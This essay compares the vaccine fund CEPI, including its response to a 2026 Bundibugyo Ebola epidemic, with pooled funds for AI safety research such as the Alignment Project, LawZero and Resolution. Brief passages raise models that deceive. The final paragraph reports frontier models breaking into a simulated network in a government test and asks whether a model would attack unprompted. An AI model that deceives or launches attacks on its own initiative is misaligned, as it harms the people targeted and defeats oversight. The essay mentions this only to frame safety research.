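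It is harder to know what a company would have done without such a clause. AstraZeneca's promise not to profit during the pandemic is CEPI's best-known success on access. Oxford's agreement with CEPI shaped the university's agreement with AstraZeneca, which also committed the company to prioritize poorer countries. But Halabi and colleagues attribute the no-profit promise largely to pressure from the university and its supporters, who might have insisted on it without CEPI. CEPI's clearest separate contribution was the right to audit AstraZeneca's no-profit calculation.

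Moderna is the closest comparison case because its contract with CEPI had such weak terms. In 2020 it sold doses to Canada, Israel, Qatar, Switzerland and the United States, charging $64–74 per course in its smaller deals, while COVAX was to pay around $2.50 per dose for AstraZeneca's vaccine. Moderna later agreed to sell COVAX up to 500 million doses, but had not shipped any by autumn 2021, according to Devex's *Moderna to supply the African Union with 110 million COVID-19 vaccines*. Gavi (2022) announced in October 2022 that the two sides had cancelled the remaining volumes as COVAX adjusted its orders to current demand. Stronger terms might have brought those doses forward to 2021, when countries were desperate for them, but they might equally have led Moderna to turn down CEPI's $1 million.

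## Vaccine development between pandemics and the 2026 Ebola epidemic

COVID-19 was a poor test of CEPI's founding idea of preparing vaccines before an outbreak, because rich governments were also paying for most of the vaccines CEPI funded. The neglected diseases on CEPI's list are a fairer test, as is the Ebola epidemic that broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) in May 2026, for which no approved vaccine existed.

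### What the standing programme has produced

| Disease | CEPI-backed vaccine | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya | Valneva's Ixchiq | US approval in November 2023; US regulators suspended the licence in August 2025 |
| Lassa fever | IAVI's viral-vector vaccine | Phase 2 in West Africa since 2024 |
| Nipah | Oxford's viral-vector vaccine | Phase 2 in Bangladesh since December 2025 |
| Rift Valley fever | Oxford's viral-vector vaccine | Phase 2 in Kenya |
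| MERS | Inovio's DNA vaccine | Reached phase 2, then Inovio dropped it |
| Marburg | Oxford's combined vaccines for several related viruses | Early development |

A viral vector is a harmless virus that carries instructions for making one protein from a dangerous virus.

Only the chikungunya vaccine has won approval. Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne disease that can cause months of joint pain, and the French company Valneva developed the vaccine, Ixchiq, with up to about $25 million from CEPI. It was an easier case than the others because travellers from rich countries will pay for protection. Valneva also received a US government voucher for the approval, which allows faster review of another drug, and sold the voucher for $103 million, about four times CEPI's offer. With these incentives, Valneva might well have finished the vaccine without CEPI.

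American regulators approved Ixchiq based on the antibodies it produced, without proof that it prevented disease in an outbreak. The vaccine contains a weakened live virus, and the regulators suspended its licence after reports that some recipients, many of them elderly, had become seriously ill. Developers of CEPI's other vaccines may also have to rely on antibody data. Bangladesh usually records only a handful of Nipah cases a year, far too few for a trial to measure protection. Lassa infects enough people in West Africa to make such a trial possible, though expensive.

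The Lassa, Nipah and Rift Valley fever vaccines are now in phase 2. Getting there took most of a decade, partly because of the switch to COVID-19 in 2020, but that is a normal pace for a vaccine. Few other funders were interested in these diseases, so CEPI's money probably made more difference here than for most of its COVID-19 vaccines.

Rwanda gave the best-known Marburg vaccine candidate mainly to health workers during its 2024 outbreak. The candidate came from the Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American non-profit, and the US government had paid for most of its development. In January 2026, PreventionWeb reports, CEPI and the EU's Horizon Europe programme announced $26.7 million for Oxford and its partners to develop vaccines that each target several filoviruses, the family that includes Marburg and all the viruses that cause Ebola disease.

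### How the 100 Days Mission is supposed to work

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, but American regulators did not authorise it until 11 months later. The 100 Days Mission aims to shorten that wait by doing as much of the work as possible before an outbreak. G7 and G20 leaders have endorsed the goal, according to CEPI.

Nobody can know which virus will cause the next epidemic, but related viruses tend to enter human cells in similar ways. Scientists can therefore choose one member of a family, work out which surface protein a vaccine should copy, and test a prototype in people. If a relative emerges, they replace the protein's genetic sequence with the new virus's version and keep the rest of the design. Earlier work on MERS gave the developers of COVID-19 vaccines this kind of head start.

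The prototype also needs a platform that is already in working order, which CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026), a briefing on the Ebola epidemic, calls "warm-ready". The platform's developers have safety data from earlier vaccines, a working manufacturing process, suppliers, and a factory that can switch products. During a Rift Valley fever outbreak in 2025, the Serum Institute of India took 16 days to make trial doses of Oxford's vaccine because it already knew how to make vaccines of that type.

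Besides the laboratory network it used for COVID-19, CEPI funds networks of animal-testing centres, trial sites and factories that it can call on in an emergency. It wants them to practise together in simulation exercises, but small outbreaks have been more informative so far. In 2022 Uganda had an outbreak of Sudan virus, another cause of Ebola disease, and the first candidate doses arrived when it was almost over. When Sudan virus returned in January 2025, doses already existed, and researchers started a vaccination trial, with CEPI among the funders, four days after Uganda declared the outbreak. The outbreak ended after about 14 cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked, but the trial did show how much time having doses ready can save.

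### The Bundibugyo epidemic

Bundibugyo virus had caused only two recorded outbreaks before 2026, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012. The third began in Ituri, a province in the DRC's conflict-ridden north-east. By 13 September the country had more than 7,200 confirmed cases and over 3,500 deaths (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026). By 29 November, WHO had counted 12,366 confirmed cases and 6,082 deaths (Infokava, *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000*, 2026). Only the West African epidemic of 2014–2016 was larger. Uganda and several other countries have recorded small numbers of cases.

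The days in the table below run from 17 May, when WHO declared an international emergency.

| Date in 2026 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Late April | – | Health workers in Bunia, Ituri's capital, report unusual fevers |
| 15 May | – | Africa CDC announces an Ebola outbreak |
| 17 May | 0 | WHO declares an international emergency |
| 1 June | 15 | CEPI announces funding for three candidates, none of them in human trials |
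| By 23 July | 67 | Oxford's vaccine enters a phase 1 trial in Britain |
| August | – | Moderna's vaccine enters a phase 1 trial in Canada |
| 25 August | 100 | Two candidates are in phase 1, and neither has authorisation |
| October | – | An efficacy trial begins in the DRC with an existing vaccine for a different Ebola virus |
| 30 November | 197 | Oxford's vaccine joins the efficacy trial |

CEPI therefore missed the 100-day goal, and six months into the epidemic no vaccine was known to work. The Associated Press' *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* (2026) reported that nobody could yet say when one would be available or what it would cost.

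CEPI emphasises that parts of the response were faster than ever before. Oxford's vaccine reached its first volunteer within 12 weeks of the first report to WHO, half the time that similar vaccines took in the West African epidemic. Moderna's took 13 weeks, slightly longer than in 2020, when the company gave its first COVID-19 dose 11 weeks after China reported the new disease.

These comparisons also leave out the time before anyone identified the virus. CEPI puts the gap between the first case and the report to WHO at less than two weeks. Wellcome's *The 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* says the virus had probably been spreading undetected for several weeks, possibly months, in part because rapid Ebola tests generally look for a different species. If Wellcome is right, the epidemic had a long head start that a vaccine fund like CEPI, which leaves surveillance to others, could not have prevented.

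### Why no vaccine was ready

Most Ebola research had focused on the virus formerly known as Zaire ebolavirus, which caused the West African epidemic and most of the outbreaks in the DRC. That research led to a licensed vaccine, Ervebo, but researchers don't know whether it protects people against Bundibugyo. The two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks had fewer than 250 cases between them, so researchers had little data and few chances to run trials.

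There seems to be no published total for earlier spending on Bundibugyo vaccines. The consulting firm Dalberg's article *The next Ebola outbreak is predictable* describes the virus as largely absent from species-specific Ebola funding. The closest award in CEPI's portfolio was the $26.7 million for combined filovirus vaccines, made four months before the epidemic.

In 2003, the virologist Thomas Geisbert showed that a single injection could protect monkeys against Ebola. *The Most Promising Ebola Vaccine Has Been Sitting on the Shelf* reports that companies were not interested because there was no market, and that his candidate Bundibugyo vaccine then went unused for about 15 years. The article relies partly on Geisbert's account, but its explanation is consistent with other evidence about this market. IAVI's candidate, one of five that CEPI has funded since the epidemic began, is based on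 material from the University of Texas Medical Branch.

| Developer | Technology | CEPI's award | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford and the Serum Institute of India | Adenovirus vector | Up to $8.6 million at first | Efficacy trial from 30 November |
| Moderna | mRNA | Up to $50 million | Phase 1 in Canada and Uganda; about to join the efficacy trial |
| IAVI | Same vector as Ervebo | Up to $3.2 million at first | Developing a manufacturing process in August |
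| Public Health Vaccines (US) | Same vector as Ervebo | $1.9 million | Preclinical in June |
| Minapharm (Egypt) | Weakened poxvirus vector | Up to $16.5 million | Preclinical in August |

The award sizes aren't directly comparable. According to CEPI (2026), Moderna's award covered the phase 1 trial and enough doses to begin large trials immediately afterwards, while the initial awards to Oxford and IAVI paid for earlier steps.

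Two weeks into the emergency, WHO's advisers had given priority to the IAVI and Oxford candidates, according to the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock*. Neither was available in a form suitable for human trials. The Oxford and Moderna candidates then moved much faster than IAVI's, although hardly any data existed on how their platforms performed against Bundibugyo. Oxford and Moderna had factories ready, whereas IAVI needed a new partner, Hilleman Laboratories, to take on its manufacturing process. IAVI's candidate had a longer history but lost its lead because nobody had paid to keep it ready for production.

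A modest investment might have changed this. CEPI's *Outbreak emergency response* (2026), a fundraising appeal, budgeted $120 million to take six Bundibugyo candidates into their first human trials. That is $20 million each, less than half a percent of what CEPI has raised since its launch. But the same argument applies to every rare virus, and nobody knew that this one would be next. Taking one candidate that far for each of 50 viruses would cost about $1 billion, more than a quarter of the budget for CEPI's third plan, not counting stored doses, which eventually expire.

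A committee that ranked viruses by past harm would reasonably have put Bundibugyo near the bottom. Preparing for families of viruses makes the choice less risky, but funders still have to choose. Filoviruses were one of the best-studied families, yet CEPI lacked a quick way to measure immune responses to Bundibugyo when the epidemic began. A fund for alignment research would also have to choose in advance which failures to prepare for, and it is much less clear which AI failures are similar enough for one solution to cover several.

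### The wait for an efficacy trial

Oxford's vaccine reached its first volunteer at most 67 days after the emergency declaration and entered its efficacy trial about 130 days later. By then, production was no longer the main obstacle. The Serum Institute made trial doses in two weeks once it had the materials, and it had made about 620,000 doses by the end of November, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). That is roughly 50 doses for every confirmed case so far.

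Part of the wait was unavoidable. Researchers needed phase 1 results on safety and immune responses, WHO's experts had to review them, and the DRC's regulator had to approve the vaccine's entry into the trial. But on day 100, CEPI and its partners were still writing the trial's protocol and assembling the group that would run it. The trial, called Tumaini, began with Ervebo in October, about five months after day one, even though that vaccine had been on the market for years.

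Researchers testing treatments were better prepared. WHO and the research consortium ISARIC had already designed PARTNERS, a trial that could test treatments for any filovirus, and according to Wellcome it started in the DRC in July. Giving a drug to patients in a treatment centre is simpler than finding and vaccinating healthy people in a war zone. Still, CEPI could have prepared a vaccine trial protocol in advance, which costs little compared with a factory.

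CEPI activated six of its networks within three days of the declaration, with mixed results. Scientists at the Uganda Virus Research Institute had tests, chemicals and blood samples from Ebola survivors, partly because of earlier CEPI support. One researcher told CEPI that without them the team would have been "just observing". Elsewhere in the laboratory network, scientists could not promptly use existing samples because nobody had negotiated agreements for moving them across borders. Places to run animal tests were also in short supply. A simulation exercise would probably have revealed both problems.

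Tumaini uses ring vaccination, in which researchers trace and vaccinate the contacts of each person with a confirmed infection. This can be efficient because it concentrates doses on the people most at risk, and an epidemic this large should produce enough cases to show whether a vaccine works. But it depends on finding the contacts, and Associated Press reported that more than six months into the epidemic, many new cases were still appearing among people nobody had been monitoring. Libnanews' *Ebola* (2026) reports that WHO had verified at least 94 attacks on health care since the emergency began. An effective vaccine would therefore help less than it would in a safer place.

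### Raising money during the epidemic

In July, CEPI estimated that its whole Bundibugyo programme, including treatments, would cost $525 million, and that it needed $270 million of this within six to nine months. At most half was secure. CEPI had already been able to commit more than $60 million to four vaccines because it had core funding to spend before donors responded.

The US State Department gave CEPI $50 million for the epidemic in June, within a month of the emergency declaration. That equals nearly a quarter of what the United States had given or pledged to CEPI by April 2026. The European Commission, South Korea and Italy also contributed. Gavi provided up to $40 million in pull funding to speed up access to experimental doses and encourage purchases of any vaccine that wins approval.

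CEPI's contribution is easier to identify in this epidemic than in the pandemic, because no rich government was ordering hundreds of millions of doses and CEPI was paying for both candidates that reached human trials first. Oxford and Moderna had developed their platforms largely with money from other sources, but they would probably not have moved this quickly on Bundibugyo without a funder. Moderna had recently stopped investing in late-stage trials of vaccines for infectious diseases, after American health agencies changed their position on vaccines, according to BioSpace's *Moderna partners with CEPI on Ebola vaccine efforts amid outbreak in Africa*.

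### Replacing the United States on bird flu

CEPI had already stepped in after the US government withdrew funding for pandemic flu vaccines. The H5N1 strain of bird flu has been spreading among American dairy cattle since 2024, and health officials worry that it could adapt to spread between people. The US government awarded Moderna $176 million in 2024 and another $590 million in January 2025 to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic flu. In May 2025, a new administration hostile to mRNA vaccines cancelled the funding, which had included the right to buy doses.

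In December 2025 CEPI agreed to pay up to $54.3 million towards a phase 3 trial of Moderna's H5 vaccine, about 7% of the value of the American award. The early trials were complete, so CEPI could build on research that American taxpayers had already funded and pay for the step the vaccine most needed next. If the vaccine wins approval, the world will have a tested design to start from in a flu pandemic.

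CEPI also obtained much better access terms than in its first contract with Moderna in 2020. Moderna agreed that in a flu pandemic it would reserve 20% of its production capacity for the vaccine to supply poorer countries at affordable prices. This fits the pattern in CEPI's earlier contracts, since CEPI was paying far more this time and Moderna had just lost its largest alternative funder.

But CEPI could not replace the rest of the American contract. The full award would have taken almost two years of the fund's average income, and CEPI does not buy doses for national stockpiles. The $54.3 million was also twice the size of the filovirus award that followed a month later. The larger sum was defensible because bird flu could kill far more people than Ebola, but replacing withdrawn funding leaves less for viruses that nobody is worried about yet. The problem is worse when the government that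 withdraws is also a donor, because CEPI's income then falls while its costs rise.

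## Pooled funds that already pay for AI safety research

Governments, companies and foundations already pay jointly for AI safety research, though with far less money than CEPI's donors spend on vaccines. The closest parallel to CEPI is the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that Britain's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. The fund takes money from several countries and from companies that build the AI systems being studied.

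### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The project opened with over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the first backers, including Canada's AI safety institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the frontier AI developer Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, with £5.6 million from OpenAI making up nearly half of the increase. Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several philanthropic and venture funds joined at the same time, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

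At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, £27 million is about $36 million, roughly what CEPI has raised in an average month. Neither announcement breaks the total down by funder, so it isn't clear how much comes from taxpayers, or whether it includes the up to £5 million in computing credits that Amazon offered.

The American and Chinese governments are not among the Alignment Project's backers, as one would expect from CEPI's donor list. More surprisingly, the project has money or credits from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, whereas no big drug company was among CEPI's launch funders. This may help get safety methods into use, since a company is more likely to read research it has paid for. But Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers are not funders, and the project's published terms don't oblige funders to adopt its findings.

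OpenAI explained in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* why it funds outside researchers. It argued that developers are better placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, while independent teams can explore conceptual ideas that would matter if today's methods stop working as models improve. This division of work is a sensible guard against many projects failing for the same reason, and it also leaves the models with the companies. The project can give researchers credits to use models through the same interface as paying customers, but its published terms don't promise closer access.

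### What grantees get and what they owe

Most grants are between £50,000 and £1 million, with an average of about £450,000 (£27 million for 60 projects). Universities and non-profits receive grants, while companies may receive investment from private funders in exchange for shares. Grantees can also get computing credits and regular advice from the Institute's researchers.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project covers all eligible costs, but it normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). A team with a one-year grant of £300,000 would have to cover the first month's costs, about £25,000, itself. A university can do that easily, but a new non-profit might not be able to. CEPI normally pays in six-monthly instalments.

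Projects generally last 6 to 24 months, and the Institute recommended only four to six months for those it funds directly. At a webinar in August 2025, an applicant pointed out that projects were supposed to start within two weeks of the funding decision, which left no time to hire anyone. The Institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables. Even so, a researcher with a secure job would take a risk by leaving it for a grant this short.

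The project has nothing like CEPI's stage gates. If a team can't finish, the Institute reviews the case and may stop funding or ask for part of it back. Milestone reports show whether the team did the work it promised, not whether its idea merits more money. Going without gates is reasonable for grants of this size. CEPI needs them because each stage of vaccine development costs much more than the last, and an alignment fund would need them too if it began paying for large experiments.

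The Alignment Project asks for broader intellectual property rights than CEPI does. Grantees own what they invent, but the project receives a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others. CEPI's public health licence usually takes effect only when a developer fails to deliver, whereas this one applies from the start. If a grantee found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, the project could let every AI developer use it free of charge.

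The Alignment Project's publication rules are weaker than CEPI's. It decides about restrictions case by case, and the Institute warned that investor-backed projects might have commercial or sensitive information to protect. A fund whose main product is knowledge should probably have stricter rules than CEPI, because other developers can't ask to use a method they have never heard of. Withholding a finding can be justified when it would help someone misuse a model, but not when the aim is to protect commercial secrets.

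### Who chooses the projects

The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The Institute shortlisted 101, and 60 projects in eight countries received funding.

Under the published procedure, the Institute's researchers, called research sponsors, judge short first-stage proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. Each shortlisted applicant then spends a few weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor. A panel assesses the full version, and a selection board makes the final decision. Sponsors can't sit on the panel, because they might favour proposals they helped write.

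That safeguard covers only the last step. More than 90% of the rejections came at the first stage, where the sponsors judged the applications themselves. The original timetable allowed about a week for that stage, though the Institute may have taken longer after seeing how many people had applied. CEPI brings in outside experts from the first round of scoring.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, but it doesn't name the funders that would do so. OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection and only increased the number of approved projects the fund could afford. The dates support this, because the Institute had planned to finish selecting projects in November 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant in February 2026. They don't show whether Anthropic or the other original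 funders influenced the selection.

Some of the money is also earmarked. CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research organisation, announced that Canada's AI safety institute would contribute up to $1 million through it for Canadian research. Grantees sign agreements with the funders supporting them, and only some funders accept applications from companies. In these respects the Alignment Project is closer to a shared application process than to CEPI's general fund, where a donor's money can go to any project the board approves. The looser arrangement probably attracted funders who would not have handed their money to a committee, but it gives nobody full control over the balance of the portfolio, and that control is one of the main reasons to pool money.

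Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist, sits on the project's advisory board, and his non-profit LawZero is one of the 60 grantees. The board also includes a Google DeepMind researcher and the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Advisers guide the direction of the research, and the Institute's rules require it to consider conflicts of interest when it selects grantees. Nothing published suggests that Bengio helped judge LawZero's application. A vaccine fund has the same problem with its scientific committee, but it has many more experts to choose from.

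One grant went to LawZero, which is working on an AI system that tracks how trustworthy its sources are, with one component proposing hypotheses and another checking them. Another went to economists at Yale and MIT who are studying how rules, incentives and deliberate forgetting could shape the behaviour of AI systems. A third went to a Stanford team that is testing a way to train models whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to steer training towards safe results. The choice was hard because the panel had no agreed test for ranking the three and had to rely on its judgement of people and ideas.

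### The second round

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute promised a second round for that summer. By mid-August, applications were closed and the Institute had written in *The Alignment Project*, its overview of the fund, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. It expected to offer other academic grants instead and gave no reason for the change.

The pool has had one round of funding so far. The Institute encouraged unsuccessful applicants to improve their proposals and try again, and about 40 of them had reached the shortlist and worked with a sponsor, so a second round would start with a stock of nearly finished proposals. Staff shortages, a change of priorities or reluctant funders could each explain the delay in holding one, and each would have very different implications for anyone planning a larger pool. A grantee with a good result in 2027 also can't be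 sure of getting money from the pool to continue. CEPI's donors also renew their pledges late and sometimes not at all, but CEPI has a five-year plan and a date by which it must ask for more money.

In August the overview listed the awards but no findings from them. There was little reason to expect any, because the grants were announced in February and projects could last up to two years.

### Smaller pools

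In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded that summer, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million. The money came from the four companies and from several philanthropists and charitable foundations. The fund was mainly meant to help independent researchers develop better ways to test models for dangerous capabilities.

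The industry being studied set up this fund, which gives it an obvious interest in what the tests look like. But testing methods have less commercial value than a better model, and rivals benefit from them equally, so it makes sense for competitors to share the cost. The fund resembles CEPI's laboratory network more than its vaccine programme. Google takes part in this fund but doesn't back the Alignment Project, so the two funds together involve one more frontier developer than either does alone.

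In June 2026 another call offered $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, the study of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. That would pay for about 17 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. Because the call covers one topic, reviewers can compare similar proposals, as they can when CEPI invites proposals for one disease. The topic also suits joint funding, because a single developer has little reason to study accidents that involve other companies' systems.

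### Canada, Germany and LawZero

The largest government commitment is up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany to a single organisation, LawZero, which announced the funding on 16 September 2026 (LawZero, 2026). Bengio had launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors, according to The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*. LawZero is developing a system it calls Scientist AI, which is meant to give evidence-based answers without pursuing its own goals and could act as a check on other companies' models.

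LawZero's announcement doesn't give each country's share of the cost. Thomas Jarzombek, a state secretary in Germany's digital ministry, told the broadcaster rbb that each would pay €100 million (rbb's *Bundesdigitalministerium* (2026)), which roughly fits the total. The two governments have not announced how long the funding will last or what LawZero must achieve to receive all of it, although "up to" suggests that some of the money is conditional.

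This looks like two national grants to one body rather than a pool, which would have a common budget and a way of choosing among applicants. Canada and Germany announced no open call and no joint committee that could later move the money to another team. The deal grew out of closer relations between the two governments, which had signed a joint declaration on AI in February. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) calls it the latest in a series of initiatives with individual partner countries.

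Each government also gets something at home. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build its computing infrastructure in Canada with two Canadian companies, Hypertec and 5C. In their statements, the ministers emphasized technological sovereignty (less dependence on foreign AI) at least as much as safety, and Canada's industry minister also mentioned jobs. The economics of public goods would predict this, because only Canada gets the data centre, which gives Ottawa a reason to pay that the research alone does not.

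Canada's reported share for LawZero is well over a hundred times the $1 million it offered the Alignment Project. Germany, CEPI's largest donor, isn't among the Alignment Project's backers. Governments that want domestic benefits may be willing to spend a great deal on AI safety, but a pool that chose projects purely on merit couldn't promise them those benefits. CEPI faces a milder form of this problem because it funds developers in its donors' countries.

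LawZero chose to be a non-profit to keep market and government pressures from affecting its work, BetaKit reported. Canada and Germany are about to become its largest funders. Their funding won't necessarily compromise the research, and both countries have less at stake in frontier AI than the United States does. But a government that wants a national AI champion may press for a useful product sooner than the scientists think is safe, and LawZero would find it hard to refuse one of its two main funders.

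### One donor and $160 million

Coefficient Giving, the American foundation formerly known as Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million in July 2026 to Resolution, a non-profit founded that June. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling the commitment "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up theoretical research on alignment, together with small and medium-sized experiments.

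Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the organisation will receive a base of $108 million, and that a further $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing power it needs. These conditions concern Resolution's ability to spend the money, not what its research must find. CEPI would release the second part only after reviewing results. Coefficient's approach may suit theory better, because nobody can predict when a proof will be found, but it leaves the donor without an agreed point at which to stop funding.

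Coefficient took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation, while the Alignment Project took about 29 weeks from its launch to the announcement of its grants. Part of the gap is because Coefficient was dealing with one team and the Institute had to sort through 800 proposals. But a single donor can also move faster because it doesn't need to agree on criteria with anyone.

Resolution's obvious weakness is that it depends on one donor. It hopes to raise more money from several sources once it has results. It also expects much more philanthropic money to enter the field, from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If that happens, organisations that can spend the money well may be scarcer than the money itself. Resolution has set aside a small budget for grants to other researchers, which would make it a minor funder itself.

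### How the funds compare with CEPI

For CEPI, "developers" in the table means vaccine companies; in the other rows it means companies that build AI models.

| Fund | Size | Who pays | Length of commitment | Conditions on results | Developers' role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI | More than $4.25 billion over ten years | Mainly governments, also foundations | Five-year plans, though some pledges are shorter | Review before each new stage | Receive grants and accept access terms |
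| Alignment Project | £27 million (about $36 million) | Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia; companies; philanthropists; venture funds | One round, with projects of up to about two years | Monthly payment after milestone reports | Help to pay, and may score applications |
| LawZero funding | Up to C$300 million | Canada and Germany | Not announced | Not announced | None in this funding |
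| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million at launch | Four AI companies and several philanthropists | Initial sum only | Grants for proposed work | Founded the fund and help to pay |
| Resolution grant | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Coefficient Giving | Not announced | Second part depends on hiring and computing needs | None in this grant |

Between July and September 2026, two organisations received pledges worth roughly ten times the whole Alignment Project. In CEPI's terms, the funders put most of their money on two candidates and a small amount on 60 others. Resolution argues for concentration because frontier developers move quickly by having many strong researchers work closely together with plenty of computing power, and safety researchers need the same conditions to keep up. If that is right, £450,000 grants to scattered university teams will always be too slow. If progress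 depends on an idea the leading groups have missed, the 60 small grants are the better use of money. Vaccine development doesn't settle the question, because a vaccine needs both a good early idea and, later, an expensive trial.

These funds are too young to judge by their results. LawZero's new funding is weeks old, and Resolution has existed for about four months. Only the AI Safety Fund dates from before 2025, and it is so small that its effect would be hard to separate from that of the companies' own testing. CEPI's Lassa and Nipah vaccines took most of a decade to reach phase 2.

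The Alignment Project could at least prepare for a fair test of its grants' effects. The Institute has assessments of 101 full proposals, so researchers could compare those that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it, as with CEPI's first COVID-19 call. They would have to choose what to measure, and the number of papers would be a poor guide to safety. A better measure might be whether any developer had changed how it trains or tests its models because of the work. The longest of the first grants should end around early 2028.

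## Arguments for and against copying CEPI for AI safety research

Nobody appears to have proposed CEPI as the template for an AI safety fund. Researchers who design international institutions for AI usually borrow from nuclear inspection, climate science or physics laboratories. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists "international health partnerships" as a precedent, alongside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. CEPI's own work on AI is about using it to develop vaccines, according to its *Artificial intelligence*. Even so, some existing proposals resemble CEPI quite closely.

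### Funds, a laboratory and a network of institutes

The closest proposal came from Western and Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who met in Venice in September 2024 for the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Gardels reprinted their recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They asked states, philanthropists, corporations and experts to support independent research through several Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, which would eventually grow to a third of spending on AI research and development. If the world spent $100 billion a year on AI research, to use a round number, the funds would need about $33 billion a year, nearly 80 times what CEPI has raised in an average year.

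The scientists used "verification" to mean methods that let a government check a developer's test results and safety measures without exposing the developer's secrets. Governments might later use such methods to check each other's claims about large training runs. The scientists also wanted an international body of AI safety authorities and rules requiring frontier developers to show that their systems were safe. They didn't expect research money to be enough without those rules.

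In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion reactor project. The project would recruit leading experts, give them engineers and computing power, and obtain models through agreements with developers. Ho and colleagues noted that AI safety may be underfunded because it is a public good, and that a joint project would let many parties contribute. They expected the American and British governments, frontier developers and civil society groups to start it, and wanted broad membership later. They cited Gavi as a model for a separate body that would spread access to AI, but they didn't cite CEPI.

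National AI safety institutes already cooperate more loosely. They formed an international network in 2024 to share resources and test models jointly, but only Britain's institute was well resourced, according to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025). *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) puts the British budget at £100 million until 2030. The American institute had $10 million, according to Curl's *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024). Each government decides what its institute works on and how much to spend, so the network needs no treaty. It also has no common budget and, as Curl points out, no formal procedure for coordinating the work.

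### What a grant-making fund would do better

European governments founded CERN in 1954 because none of them could afford its machines alone. In an essay on a "CERN for AI", the British think tank Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped design and build CERN's largest accelerator over a decade. Alignment research needs expensive computing power, but it doesn't need one indivisible machine.

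Curl compared the budgets of 20 international organisations and estimated that a joint research body for AI would cost $1–10 billion a year. Research on AI risks alone would probably cost less, he argued, because researchers can test and adjust existing models instead of training new ones. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, produces leading research while spending about $30 million a year on computing. These are rough comparisons from 2024, but they suggest a fund of CEPI's size could pay for a lot of useful work.

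A laboratory also has to hire people away from their current jobs. Ho and colleagues worried that their project would draw safety researchers away from frontier developers, where they can see how engineers build the systems and warn them of problems. They suggested letting company researchers hold a second post at the project. A grant-making fund would be less disruptive because it could pay researchers where they already work, although it would still compete with companies for new graduates.

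Sharing results would also be easier than sharing vaccine doses. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that people can easily copy algorithms and trained models, but not computer chips. Using a safety method may still require extra computing power or delay a product, so free access doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it.

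### The missing equivalent of a vaccine trial

At its launch, CEPI could give donors a measurable target of two promising vaccine candidates against each of MERS, Lassa and Nipah, as Chemistry World's *Fund attempting to raise $1 billion to develop vaccines* reported. An alignment fund could promise to support 60 projects, but not that any of them would make a future model safe.

The scientists in Venice said that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They wanted developers of the most capable systems to submit a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system's design makes serious harm unlikely. Other industries already use safety cases, so regulators know how to read them. But an AI developer's safety case could only be as good as the methods behind it, and the fund would be trying to invent those methods.

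Tests can also become obsolete quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network for models to break into. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The Institute called GPT-6.2 Astra's result a minimum estimate of its ability. The test measured whether a model could carry out an attack, but alignment researchers need to know whether it would attack without being asked.

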